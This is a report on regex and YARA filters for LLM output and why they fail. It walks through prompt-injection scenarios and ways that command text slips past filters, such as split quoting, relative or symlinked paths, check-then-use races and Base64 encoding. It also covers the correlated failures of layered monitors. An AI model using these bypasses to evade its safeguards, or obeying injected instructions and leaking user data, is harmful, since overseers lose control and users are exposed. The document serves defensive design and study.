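# Pattern-based filtering of AI output: why removing text that looks like commands or files is a leaky safeguard

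## What these filters do and where they sit

A pattern filter searches text for fixed character patterns and acts on each match. Developers often apply one to the output of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to stop text that looks like a command, script, path or file from reaching software that would act on it. They usually write the patterns as regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for a set of strings. Such filters are common and need few resources, but people who work on AI security disagree about how much protection they give.

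### From text to action

A model's output is a string of characters that has no effect until another program acts on it. This report calls any such program an interpreter, whether it is a browser, a database, a program that writes files, or a shell, which runs the commands people type into a terminal. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a request, the developer's code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text.

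Suppose a patient asks an assistant for a script that prints a reminder, and the model replies:

    Here is a reminder script for your echocardiogram.
    ```sh
    echo "Clinic at 9:00"
    ```
    The time zone in /etc/timezone should read Europe/London.

The `echo` command prints whatever follows it and is among the least harmful commands. The three backticks open a code block, and "sh" labels its contents as shell code.

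A web page shows the code from the reply as text in a box, and no reminder prints unless the patient copies the command into a terminal. But if the reply had contained JavaScript and the page had inserted it unaltered, the browser would have run it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists this failure in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*.

The same reply has an immediate effect if it goes to an agent, a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions it proposes. The program extracts the code block and passes `echo "Clinic at 9:00"` to a shell, which prints the words on the screen. If it passed on the whole reply, the shell would look for a program named "Here" and report an error. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, supports two ways of getting the command from the reply. The model can fill in a structured tool call, with separate fields for the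 tool and its arguments, or it can write one specially labelled code block per turn, which the program finds by its label. EvalScope copies the set-up of mini-swe-agent, an agent that has no tool except a shell, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Mini-swe-agent therefore does everything on a computer through shell commands extracted from the model's replies.

A reply written to disk takes longer to have an effect. Aider's *Edit formats* describes a coding assistant that asks the model to put a file's path just before a code block containing the whole file, or to send only the changed lines as a patch. If the clinic script were saved as `reminder.sh`, it would do nothing until something ran it. Some systems, such as the program in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local*, write each code block to a file and then execute the file. In the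 related toolkit AG2, a policy for each language determines whether the program executes a block or only saves it, so the outcome depends on the block's language label.

Command-shaped text is output that resembles something a shell, database, browser or agent program could execute, such as `echo "Clinic at 9:00"` or the database query `SELECT name FROM visits;`. File-shaped text resembles a file name, a path or the contents of a file, such as the path `/etc/timezone` or a patch in Aider's format. Both definitions depend on what the text looks like, so a line counts as command-shaped whether it appears in a beginner's tutorial or is being sent to a shell.

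A pattern filter sits somewhere between the model and the interpreter, and it can act only on text that passes through it. AWS describes one gap in *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. AWS customers can set regexes to search the text of prompts and replies, but the filter doesn't examine the arguments of a tool call. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address arrives intact. Microsoft's program has a more basic problem. According to its description, it uses regexes to check shell code against a list of dangerous commands, but the class contains no such check. It writes the code from the block to a file and runs it.

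### A sample filter of three rules

The Open Group (2024), the consortium behind the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines a widely used version of regex notation. Most characters stand for themselves, so the regex `cat` matches those three letters wherever they occur, including in "concatenate". A few characters have special meanings. `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks the end, so `^ab` matches in "abcdef" but not in "cdefab". A vertical bar separates alternatives, and round brackets group them. `[abc]` matches one character from the list, and `[^abc]` matches one character that isn't in it. An asterisk means zero or more of whatever comes just before it.

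That is enough notation for a small filter:

    Rule A:   echo
    Rule B:   (^| )/etc/[^ ]*
    Rule C:   ^```(sh|bash|shell)$

Rule A matches the letters "echo" anywhere and stands in for a rule against a dangerous command. Rule B matches the start of a line or a space, followed by `/etc/` and any run of non-space characters. It finds paths that begin with `/etc/`, the folder where Linux keeps many system settings, but not `/home/ana/etc/notes`. When several matches could start at the same place, POSIX takes the longest, so rule B covers the whole path. Rule C matches the opening line of a code block labelled as shell, and the filter counts everything down to the closing backticks as part of the match. The filter reads one line at a time, as many Unix tools do, so `^` and `$` match the start and end of a line.

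The filter finds four matches in the clinic reply. Rule B catches `/etc/timezone` and rule C catches the code block. Rule A matches twice, once on the command and once on the first four letters of "echocardiogram". The search can't distinguish a medical test from a command because it compares characters and has no information about which program, if any, will read them.

Filters in real use are longer but similar. AG2's *ShellExecutor*, a component that runs shell commands for an agent, comes with 20 regexes, each with its own error message. Several forbid deleting system folders or formatting disks, and one forbids overwriting certain files under `/etc/`. If a command violates a rule, the component raises an error instead of running it. Otherwise, it passes the string to the shell unchanged.

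### What the filter does on a match

The least selective action is to block the whole reply. The patient would then get an error message and lose the harmless sentence about the time zone along with the code.

Stripping deletes the matched text and passes on the rest. NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*, part of the manual for a library that screens model output, offers developers both "reject" and "omit" (stripping), and recommends "reject" as safer for systems in real use. Stripping with rule A alone would turn "your echocardiogram" into "your cardiogram", a different test, and the patient would have no sign of the change.

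Masking replaces each match with a visible marker, such as `{EMAIL}` in AWS. With rule B and a marker for paths, the last line of the reply would become "The time zone in {PATH} should read Europe/London." The reader loses the path but can see that something is missing. AWS also has a setting that only reports the match and leaves the text unchanged, which suits a developer who wants to know how often a rule fires before using it to block anything.

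The filter can also pause the action until a person approves or rejects it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the user the proposed command, and the user can approve it once, approve it and skip later prompts for similar commands, or reject it. A user who rejects it can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal. This lets a person decide, but every match causes an interruption, and the method works only when someone is there to answer.

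### Denylists and allowlists

The sample filter is a denylist, a list of forbidden patterns, and it lets through anything that doesn't match one. An allowlist contains permitted patterns, and the system refuses anything else or sends it for review. An allowlist for the clinic might permit only `date` and `cal`, two commands that show the date and a calendar. It would block `echo` and every other command, including ones its author had never heard of.

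Chen and Lin (2026) formally define the denylist in *One Goal, Many Commands*. A deny rule *r* takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false, and a list *L* blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule *r* in *L*. The definition doesn't specify how a rule decides, so it covers regexes as well as simpler wildcards. Chen and Lin draw two consequences from it. A rule responds to what a command looks like, but the command's effect on the machine is determined only when it runs. And because the list contains only deny rules, it blocks only what its writers thought to include.

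Many products use both kinds. The voice assistant in *AnovaX* (2026) turns a spoken request into a plan of up to eight steps, and a short program checks the plan before any step runs. Every step must use one of eleven permitted tools. The program also searches the user's words and every text field in the plan for about thirty forbidden patterns, and rejects the whole plan if it finds one.

When lists overlap, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A developer therefore can't forbid a family of commands and then make an exception for one of them. Chen and Lin describe the same three kinds of rules, with the denylist taking priority, as the common practice among agents that work in a terminal.

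### Two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error: a false negative, where it lets harmful output through, and a false positive, where it blocks or alters legitimate output. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives one definition as a security tool wrongly classifying benign content as malicious. The table shows how rule A filters output before it reaches a shell, treating printing a message to the screen as harmful for the sake of the example.

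| | Rule A matches | Rule A does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful output** | True positive: `echo "Clinic at 9:00"` | False negative: `printf "Clinic at 9:00"`, a different command that prints the same words |
| **Legitimate output** | False positive: "your echocardiogram" | True negative: "should read Europe/London" |

A filter's false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate outputs it blocks or alters. Because the two rates have different denominators, a developer can't work out one from the other. A filter that catches most harmful outputs may still block or alter a lot of legitimate text.

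Changing a rule to reduce one kind of error often increases the other. If rule A became `^echo `, with a space at the end, it would no longer match "echocardiogram", but it would miss `date; echo "Clinic at 9:00"`, where the command comes second on its line. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both errors in filters for agents that run code. It notes that these filters miss harm in the meaning of valid code, and that aggressive versions produce false positives that make the agent less useful.

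An output's cell in the table depends on its text and on what interprets it. The line `echo "Clinic at 9:00"` counts as harmful there because a shell is about to run it. If the same line appeared on a web page, where the patient only reads it, blocking it would be a false positive.

### Where harmful output comes from

Harmful output has three sources, and OWASP's example scenarios include all of them. One is a mistake by the model. In one scenario, a chatbot's reply goes unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance without any attack having taken place.

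An attacker may also plant instructions in material that the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. OWASP describes a tool that summarises a web page containing instructions addressed to the model. The user only asked for a summary, but the model collects sensitive content from their conversation and sends it to the attacker's server.

The user may also be the attacker. OWASP gives the example of a person who writes a prompt to make the model return JavaScript, which then runs in a victim's browser.

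A model that makes a mistake will mostly write a command in its usual form, which is the form the rule's writer had in mind. An attacker can look for another form, and a hostile user can watch what the filter blocks and try again. Anthropic makes this distinction in its instructions for Claude Code, which say that a deny rule covers the way the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A filter's good record against mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it will stop attacks.

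### The dispute

Some developers and researchers defend pattern filters as a useful first layer in front of stronger controls. Others consider them an unsound boundary because the filter and the interpreter can parse the same text differently. Some would replace pattern matching with parsing commands or asking a model to judge them, while others would focus on limiting what output can do once it reaches an interpreter. The factual disagreements are about how much harmful output gets through, how much legitimate text is lost, and whether a filter misleads the people who rely on it.

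## The case for pattern filters as a cheap first layer

The toolmakers who defend pattern filters don't present them as sufficient. NVIDIA, whose filter is among the best documented, intends it mainly for agents and as an addition to other security controls. The toolmakers argue that a developer who will need several layers of protection anyway can start with one that takes very few resources and removes the obvious cases, then leave the difficult cases to better ones.

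### Speed, consistency and legibility

A regex search compares characters, which an ordinary processor does very quickly. *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, from the monitoring software company Splunk, gives a figure of under 5 milliseconds. In Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a single regex took about 6 milliseconds to check a prompt, and a small AI classifier took about 90. Full language models are slower still. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) measured 2.5 seconds for each request that a local model reviewed. Some systems call a model once to check the prompt and again to check the reply. With the main model's own call, that makes three in a row, which took 10 to 15 seconds in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026).

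Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends running regexes first and sending only what passes to a model for judgement. If the filter blocks 1% of replies, the model still has to read the other 99%, so the bill falls by only 1%. A better argument for the filter is that it adds almost no delay, since 6 milliseconds on top of a 2.5-second review is an increase of about a quarter of 1%. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* also includes a set-up for developers who can't afford a second model, which uses only regexes and other built-in detectors and makes no model calls.

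A regex also returns the same result on the same text every time, and a list of regexes changes only when somebody edits it. A developer can therefore reproduce a failure, write a test for it and expect the same result next month. Model judges are harder to keep constant. When Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of a model from a provider, a different version responded in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field in the record of each call.

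No wording can override a regex match, although different wording may avoid the match. Temporal, which makes software for running long multi-step programs, relies on this in *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. It argues that a decision with real consequences shouldn't rest on a model alone, because prompt injection can manipulate models and they also make things up. In Temporal's design, a model judges the ambiguous cases, and fixed rules override its verdict whenever they find a clear violation. The system keeps the model's reasoning next to the override so that a reviewer can read both. The rules run after the model as a safety net, so they don't save any model calls.

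Pattern filters are easier to audit than classifiers because people can read the rules, though this helps more with finding bad rules than with noticing missing ones. Red Hat's article includes a longer list of regexes for prompts, one of which is `enter .* mode`, where `.*` matches any text. An auditor who reads that line can predict that it will block a question about how to enter recovery mode on a laptop, and in Red Hat's test it did. Nobody could predict the classifier's verdict by reading its 200 million parameters, but it correctly allowed the question.

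Defenders of pattern filters say the rules catch common mistakes and copied attacks. Red Hat's list includes the name of a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its restrictions), and it blocked a prompt containing that name. Such a rule takes one line to write and works as long as people keep pasting the same text.

### NVIDIA's injection detection

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library of checks that developers can place before or after a model. Its check for output that looks like commands, called "injection detection", uses rules written in YARA, a pattern language from malware detection. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) cites public collections of YARA rules and a tool that scans files and running processes with them. Part of YARA's appeal is that many security teams already know it. NVIDIA's tutorial *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails* also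 describes the rules as "easy to audit".

A rule generally has two sections, according to YARA's manual: the strings to look for, and a condition that determines whether the rule as a whole matches. The tutorial demonstrates the format with a harmless custom rule, which isn't one of the library's defaults:

    rule reject_ethernet {
      strings:
        $string = "ethernet" nocase
      condition:
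        $string
    }

The first line names the rule. The strings section labels the letters "ethernet" as `$string`, and `nocase` makes the match ignore capitalization. The condition is just the label, so the rule matches any reply that contains those letters. In the tutorial, the prompt is to explain Ethernet headers, and the filter blocks the model's answer.

YARA can be more selective than this. The keyword `fullword` limits a match to whole words, so a YARA version of rule A could catch the command `echo` without matching "echocardiogram". A condition can also combine several strings. A rule that required both `echo` and the opening line of a shell code block would ignore a sentence about echoes in a cave, but it would also miss the command if the model wrote it without a code block.

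NVIDIA sorts the default rules into four categories and says when to use each. One category covers Jinja, a program that builds pages by filling in placeholders such as `{{ name }}`.

| Category | What the rules look for | When NVIDIA recommends them |
|---|---|---|
| `code` | Python code that uses shells, networking and similar functions | Another function or a code interpreter receives the output |
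| `sqli` | SQL injection: text that would change what a database query does | The output becomes part of a query |
| `template` | Template injection: expressions that Jinja would evaluate | Jinja renders the output; usually paired with `code` |
| `xss` | Cross-site scripting: Markdown or JavaScript that would act in the reader's browser | A page renders the output directly as HTML or Markdown |

The developer is therefore supposed to start from the interpreter and choose rules to suit it. None of the four categories is meant for bare shell commands, file paths or patches, so a developer who wanted to stop the clinic's `echo` command would have to write a rule. However, rules that a developer writes directly into the configuration replace the default rules instead of adding to them.

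When a rule matches, "reject" replaces the reply with an apology that names the category of rule. NVIDIA's pages differ on whether a second action, "omit", deletes the matched text or masks it, which matters to a reader who needs to know that something is missing. A third action, "sanitize", is supposed to pass the content on in a form that won't run, but NVIDIA hasn't implemented it. *nemo_microservices.types.shared.injection_detection*, an NVIDIA reference page for programmers, ranks it the least safe of the three.

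The tutorial applies the default rules to two requests. A question about a stretch of coast in North Carolina gets a normal answer. A request for a Python script that fetches weather data gets the apology, because the script uses networking packages. The script is harmless, but a developer whose code interpreter would run it may well want to block anything that opens a network connection. The same refusal is a false positive in a coding assistant whose replies people only read.

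Another of NVIDIA's examples shows how easily a developer can leave the filter off. The filter runs only if the configuration both names the rules and adds the filter to the steps that follow the model's reply. *Agentic Security* explains this, then gives a worked example that omits the second part. The prompt in that example requests much the same weather script, and the output contains the whole script with no refusal or warning, presumably because the filter never ran.

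### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth means using several protections so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all of them is the product of their individual miss rates.

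Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs and a pattern filter misses 20% of them, or 200. A second layer, which also misses 20%, checks those 200. If its failures are independent of the filter's, it misses 40, so the two layers together let through 4% of the harmful outputs.

The calculation assumes that the 200 outputs that passed the filter are no harder for the second layer than the 800 that didn't. If both layers miss exactly the same outputs, the second catches none of the 200 and the joint miss rate stays at 20%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between:

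    joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 0.2, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0 gives 4%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, and a correlation of 1 gives 20%. At 0.5 the second layer is still worth having because it cuts misses from 20% to 12%, but a developer who expected 4% would face three times as much harmful output. The formula also requires both layers to examine the same text, which they don't if the first filter strips its matches before passing the text on.

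A regex filter and a language model work in very different ways, so they plausibly make different mistakes. Yang tested this on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. A set of 174 regex rules missed 13.4% of them, and a model judge missed 10.5%. If these failures were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Two model judges shared far more of their misses. Each missed 10.5%, so independent failures would give a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%.

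This is the best evidence for keeping a pattern filter in a system that already has a model judge. Yang also counted how many of the misses from stacks of three judges one more layer would catch. Depending on the stack, the regex rules caught 17 to 28 and a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Those counts treat sending an action to a human as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules' advantage nearly disappears. They catch 3 in most stacks and 22 in one, while the fourth judge catches none in most and 21 in one.

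A filter's score on its own was a poor predictor of how much it improved the whole stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the three-judge stacks had missed. A developer deciding whether to add a filter should therefore measure the whole stack with and without it.

Yang's result has two large limits. The rule writers had tuned or repaired the rules on two of the three test sets. On the third, which covered unfamiliar cases, the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions, and their misses overlapped more with the judges' misses. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the defences, and Yang warns developers who face one not to rely on the result.

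Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards around a chat model. They could not distinguish the overlap in failures between any two safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get through than others, whatever the defence. Most of the safeguards were not pattern filters, and they were guarding against harmful answers, not commands, so the result is only loosely applicable here. But it does show that layers that look different may not fail independently when someone is trying to beat them.

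Adding layers, however, increases false positives, because any one layer can block a reply. If two independent layers each block 5% of legitimate replies, together they block 9.75%. A first layer that runs in milliseconds can also create a lot of work for people. When the defence that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined ran its rules and similarity check without the slower model review, it referred 68.5% of all requests to a human.

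### Where the view is strongest

Pattern filters work best when the output format is narrow. Suppose the clinic's program needs only an appointment time from the model. The filter can then be an allowlist with one regex, `^[0-9][0-9]:[0-9][0-9]$`, which matches two digits, a colon and two more digits. "09:00" passes, and no shell command fits the format. The regex would still accept "99:99" or the time of another patient's appointment, so the program has to check the value as well. This method doesn't work for an assistant that writes whole scripts, because its legitimate output contains commands.

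The developer also needs to know which interpreter will receive the output. Rules for SQL may suit a reply that goes to a database, but they are irrelevant if a colleague later displays the same reply on a web page. The case for pattern filters is also stronger when the danger is accidental and nobody is trying to get past the rules.

Finally, something behind the filter should limit the damage when it misses, preferably without parsing the text in the same way. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, still finds ones where an image address in a model's reply can carry private data to an attacker's server when the browser loads the image. A filter could search replies for suspicious addresses, and a content security policy could give the browser a list of sites it may load images from. If the filter misses an address because of how it is written, the browser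 still won't load the image unless the site is on the list.

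## The case against: the filter and the interpreter read text differently

A pattern filter checks the characters in a piece of text, but any harm comes from what an interpreter does with them. Critics argue that because the filter and the interpreter don't always treat text the same way, adding rules can't turn a filter into a security boundary, a control that holds even when someone is trying to get past it. If the two always treated text the same way, a developer could keep adding rules until the filter covered every dangerous command.

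In many coding agents, one program parses a command to decide whether to allow it, then passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again by its own rules. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) ran the same commands through vendors' unmodified checks and through a real shell in an isolated container. It found cases where a check allowed a command whose effects broke the policy.

### How a shell processes a line

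The Open Group sets out the order of the steps in its standard for the shell language. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, from the manual for the widely used shell Bash, gives a shorter list in the same order. Here is a harmless example of two lines:

    day="Monday morning"
    echo "Clinic:" $day > ~/reminder.txt

The first line stores two words under the name `day`. The second prints a reminder, and the `>` sends it to a file instead of the screen. The table shows, step by step, how the shell processes the second line.

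| Step | What the shell does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token recognition | Breaks the line into words and operators, with quotation marks still in place | `echo`, `"Clinic:"`, `$day`, `>`, `~/reminder.txt` |
| Parsing | Groups the tokens into commands | One command, whose output goes to a file |
| Expansion | Replaces variables and other shorthand with their values | `$day` becomes `Monday morning` |
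| Field splitting | Splits the results of unquoted expansions, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks | `Monday` and `morning` become separate words |
| Pathname expansion | Replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files | No change, because the line has no patterns |
| Quote removal | Deletes the quotation marks that were in the original words | `"Clinic:"` becomes `Clinic:` |
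| Redirection | Works out the file's full path and opens the file | `~/reminder.txt` becomes `/home/ana/reminder.txt` |
| Execution | Finds the command and runs it with its arguments | `echo` receives `Clinic:`, `Monday` and `morning` |

The line contains neither "Monday" nor `/home/ana`. The shell got "Monday" from the previous line and `/home/ana` from a setting that records the user's home folder. A rule against writing to `/home/ana` would find no match, even though the command writes a file there.

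Quotation marks cause a simpler mismatch. The next line prints the same words as the clinic's original command:

    e"ch"o "Clinic at 9:00"

Rule A doesn't match `e"ch"o` because there are quotation marks after the e and before the o. The shell starts a token at the e and continues to the next unquoted space, because under the standard the end of a quoted stretch doesn't end the token. With nothing to expand, the shell then removes the quotation marks, which leaves `echo`, and runs it. Rule A checked the text before the quotation marks were removed, but the shell chose which program to run afterward.

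Deleting all quotation marks before searching would catch this line, but it would give wrong answers elsewhere because the shell removes quotes last. The command `echo '$day'` prints the four characters `$day`, because single quotes prevent expansion. Without the quotes, it prints "Monday morning". A filter that deleted the quotes first would treat the two commands as identical.

The mismatch also causes false positives. In `date # echo the time to the patient`, the shell shows the date and ignores everything from the `#` onwards as a comment, but Rule A still matches a word in that comment.

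A filter that checks a whole script in advance also has to predict how each command will change the meaning of later ones. The Open Group's standard requires a shell that is reading a program to execute each complete command before it breaks the next one into tokens, so one command can affect how the shell interprets the next, as the first line of the example did by setting `day`. Sometimes the filter can't predict these changes without running part of the script. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell replaces `$(date)` with the output of `date`, so the final text doesn't exist until `date` has run.

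Shells also differ from one another. The standard leaves many results unspecified, including what happens when a command has one of several dozen common names, such as `source` or `print`. A filter's author would need to copy the behaviour of the particular shell that will receive the text, and recheck the copy whenever that shell changes.

Products that many developers use have had this kind of flaw. In 2025 Anthropic fixed errors in how Claude Code parsed shell commands when checking that they were read-only. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 1.0.93 as the corrected version. Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes five security advisories from October 2026 about coding agents and related tools, including two in which the approval check parsed a command differently from the shell. Mistral had already fixed one of the two in version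 2.25.4 of its agent, Vibe. The other, in Roo Code, will stay unfixed because its developers had ended the project. Vibe's check used a parser for the shell language, so the problem isn't limited to regexes.

### Many programs, one effect

Even if a filter parsed every line exactly as the shell does, and so could identify which program was about to run and with which arguments, it would still need information about what that program does.

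Besides `echo` and `printf`, the clinic's reminder could come from `cat`, which prints the contents of a file, or from Python, which has its own print function. These are separate programs in everyday use, not disguised forms of `echo`, so a filter that looks for `echo` would miss them even if it parsed every command perfectly.

Saved files are another way past the filter. If a coding assistant has written the clinic script to `reminder.sh`, the command `sh reminder.sh` prints the reminder without containing the word "echo" or the message. To judge the command, the filter would have to read the script and any further scripts it runs.

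Even a command's name doesn't determine which program runs. When the name contains no slash, the shell checks its special built-in commands, then functions defined by the user or an earlier line, then the standard's other built-in utilities, and finally a list of folders. A command named `remind` may therefore print a message on one computer, delete old appointments on another, and fail on a third because the shell finds nothing with that name.

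A denylist meant to block an effect has to include every program that can produce it. General-purpose languages such as Python can produce almost any effect, and users can install new programs or write their own after the list is finished. Chen and Lin chose the title *One Goal, Many Commands* for this reason. How often real denylists miss such equivalents has to be measured.

One command can also have many effects. The usually harmless `echo`, for example, can overwrite a file when used with `>`. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a checker for agents' shell commands that classifies each command as a read or a write. It gives a low risk score to reading an ordinary system file and a high one to writing to it. Files that hold secrets get a high score either way, because reading a password is already harmful. Rule B, however, matches `/etc/timezone` whether the command displays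 the time zone or changes it.

An allowlist such as the clinic's `date` and `cal` has no such gaps, but only while the permitted commands are narrow. If the clinic added `python` so that the assistant could do sums, the list would permit nearly everything Python can do. The filter also has to parse a command correctly before comparing its name with the list, and both October mismatches involved allowlists.

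### One file, several names

A path is a name for a file, and one file can have several names. Rule B matches `/etc/timezone`, which starts from the top of the file system. But if the agent is working in the folder `/etc`, `timezone` alone refers to the same file. If the agent is in `/home/ana`, `../../etc/timezone` does too, where each `..` means "the folder above". Rule B matches neither of these relative paths. The rule's author could add a pattern for `..`, but no pattern can identify `timezone` as a path, because the word also appears in ordinary sentences and the file it refers to depends on the current folder.

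Links give files more names. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that contains the path of another file or folder, and a program that opens the link normally gets the target. Ana could create a symlink named `zone` that leads to `/etc/timezone`. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to look up. To tell whether two hard links name the same file, a program has to compare the identification numbers that the operating system gives to files.

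Windows and macOS usually treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as one file, while Linux usually treats them as two. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, creates a similar problem. The é in `café.txt` can be written as a single character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but macOS normally treats them as the same name and Linux normally doesn't. A filter may therefore confuse two separate files if it ignores these differences on Linux, or treat a single file as two if it respects them on macOS.

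The usual answer is canonicalisation, rewriting equivalent forms into one standard form before checking them. For a path, the program starts from the current folder if the path is relative, replaces `~` with the user's home folder, follows any symbolic links, works out each `..`, and applies the system's rules for case and Unicode. It then compares the result with the folders the agent may use.

A program can't do all of this by editing text. Suppose `/home/ana/current` is a symbolic link to `/srv/clinic/2026`, and the model supplies this path:

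    /home/ana/current/../notes.txt

When Linux opens the path, it follows the link `current` to `/srv/clinic/2026`, then goes up one folder and opens `/srv/clinic/notes.txt`. Canceling `current` against the `..` that follows it would instead give `/home/ana/notes.txt`, which is a different file. Only a program that looks up the link can determine which file Linux will open.

The final comparison also needs care. If the agent may use `/home/ana/clinic`, a check that only tests whether a path begins with those characters will also allow `/home/ana/clinic-archive`, which is a different folder. Claude Code once compared prefixes like this instead of canonical paths, according to another entry in GitLab's database. Anthropic fixed the check and forced users to update from versions before 1.0.24.

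Canonicalisation can be applied to commands too. The checker that Liu and colleagues built rewrites each command before judging it, without running anything. It removes outer layers such as a shell that only starts another shell, standardises quotation marks and escape characters, decodes some encoded text, expands paths and follows symbolic links. It keeps the original next to the rewritten version so that later rules can match either one. Standardising quotation marks would deal with the clinic example. However, Liu and colleagues limit the process, including how many links the checker follows, and they don't try to recover the full meaning of a command. Canonicalisation reduces the number of forms that a rule has to cover, but a rule can still miss forms that the rewriting doesn't handle.

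The security company Wiz reported in July 2026 that six coding assistants had a related problem with symbolic links. They could write to a file outside the project when the user thought the edit was to a file inside it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the company added the missing link check in version 1.69.0 of the software behind its assistant. Wiz's *GhostApproval* also lists fixes from Cursor and Google, and describes work at Augment and Windsurf as in progress.

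Anthropic rejected the report because, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, the user had chosen to trust the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. That is a fair point about who made the decision, but if the prompt shows the link and not the file it leads to, approving an edit to the link is weak evidence of consent to editing the file. Current versions of Claude Code do resolve links.

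### Between the check and the use

A canonical path describes the file system at one moment. Suppose a program resolves every link in the path `notes.txt`, confirms that the file is inside the permitted folder, and then opens `notes.txt` by name. If another program replaces `notes.txt` with a link to a file in a different folder between the check and the open, the first program opens a file it never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The program interprets the name the same way both times, but the name refers to a different file by the time the program opens it.

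Anthropic fixed an error of this type in version 0.87.0 of its Python toolkit for developers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) describes a tool that lets a model store notes in files. One version of the tool checked the fully resolved path but then read and wrote using the original, unresolved path. The danger was limited because an attacker already needed permission to write to the notes folder, and GitLab's database rates the flaw as medium severity.

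A program can avoid many of these races by opening the file first, checking what it has opened, and then reading or writing through that same open file. Later changes to the name don't matter because the program doesn't look it up again. A text filter can't do this because it only examines the path, and a different program opens the file later. The delay may be a few thousandths of a second in an automatic system, or several minutes if a person has to approve the action. Liu and colleagues accept this limit in their own checker, which they describe as an addition to sandboxing and race-safe enforcement, not a replacement for them.

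### Text that carries a file

Output can also include a file's contents. These remain text until a program unpacks them into a file. That program determines where the file begins and ends, what it contains and what it is named. A filter that runs before the program can check the resulting file only if it works out the same boundaries, contents and name.

The labelled code block is the most familiar format. Suppose the model puts a guide for new staff in a code block, and the guide includes a short code example with its own backticks. A program that stops at the first closing backticks saves only part of the guide, while one that keeps track of the inner block saves all of it. If the filter uses one method and the file writer uses the other, they treat different lines as part of the file.

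The shell has a format of its own for this, which The Open Group calls a here-document:

    cat > reminder.txt <<END
    Clinic on $day
    END

The shell passes the lines between the first line and the one that contains only `END` to `cat`, and the `>` sends the output to `reminder.txt`. If `day` holds "Monday", the file will contain "Clinic on Monday". But if `'END'` were in quotes on the first line, the shell would switch off expansion and the file would contain the characters `$day`. Those quotation marks affect every line of the file, even if there are hundreds, so a filter that reads one line at a time can't determine what the shell will write.

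In a patch, lines to remove usually begin with a minus sign and lines to add with a plus sign:

    -reminders = off
    +reminders = on

Neither line is a command, and none of the three sample rules matches either one. But if the clinic's software reads this setting each morning, the patch makes it send reminders to every patient. The effect depends on the rest of the file and the program that uses it, and the filter has access to neither. Some patches also fail because the lines they are meant to replace have changed since the model read them. To check the result, a developer has to apply the patch to a copy of the file and inspect the copy.

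Encoding data hides its contents from a plain character search. Base64, which email programs use to send attachments, represents any data with 64 printable characters. In Base64, the word "Clinic" becomes `Q2xpbmlj`. A regex that searches for "Clinic" doesn't match this, but a program that decodes the text recovers the word exactly. The filter could decode everything that looks like Base64, but many ordinary words and product codes also contain only permitted characters. Its rules would also have to account for whether the next program decodes the text, because a program that only displays `Q2xpbmlj` on a web page shows the patient eight meaningless characters.

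Checking the output after it is unpacked can solve part of the problem. If the system unpacks it into a temporary folder, a scanner can examine the finished files before anything runs them, without having to infer where a code block ends or how a patch applies. The scanner must still predict what the files will do when an interpreter reads them, which raises the same difficulties as shell commands.

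### Recognising the whole input first

Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of thought in computer security, regards these failures as one kind of error. It treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, with a grammar that defines exactly which strings belong to it. The program should check that the whole input belongs to that language before acting on any part of it, and reject any input that doesn't.

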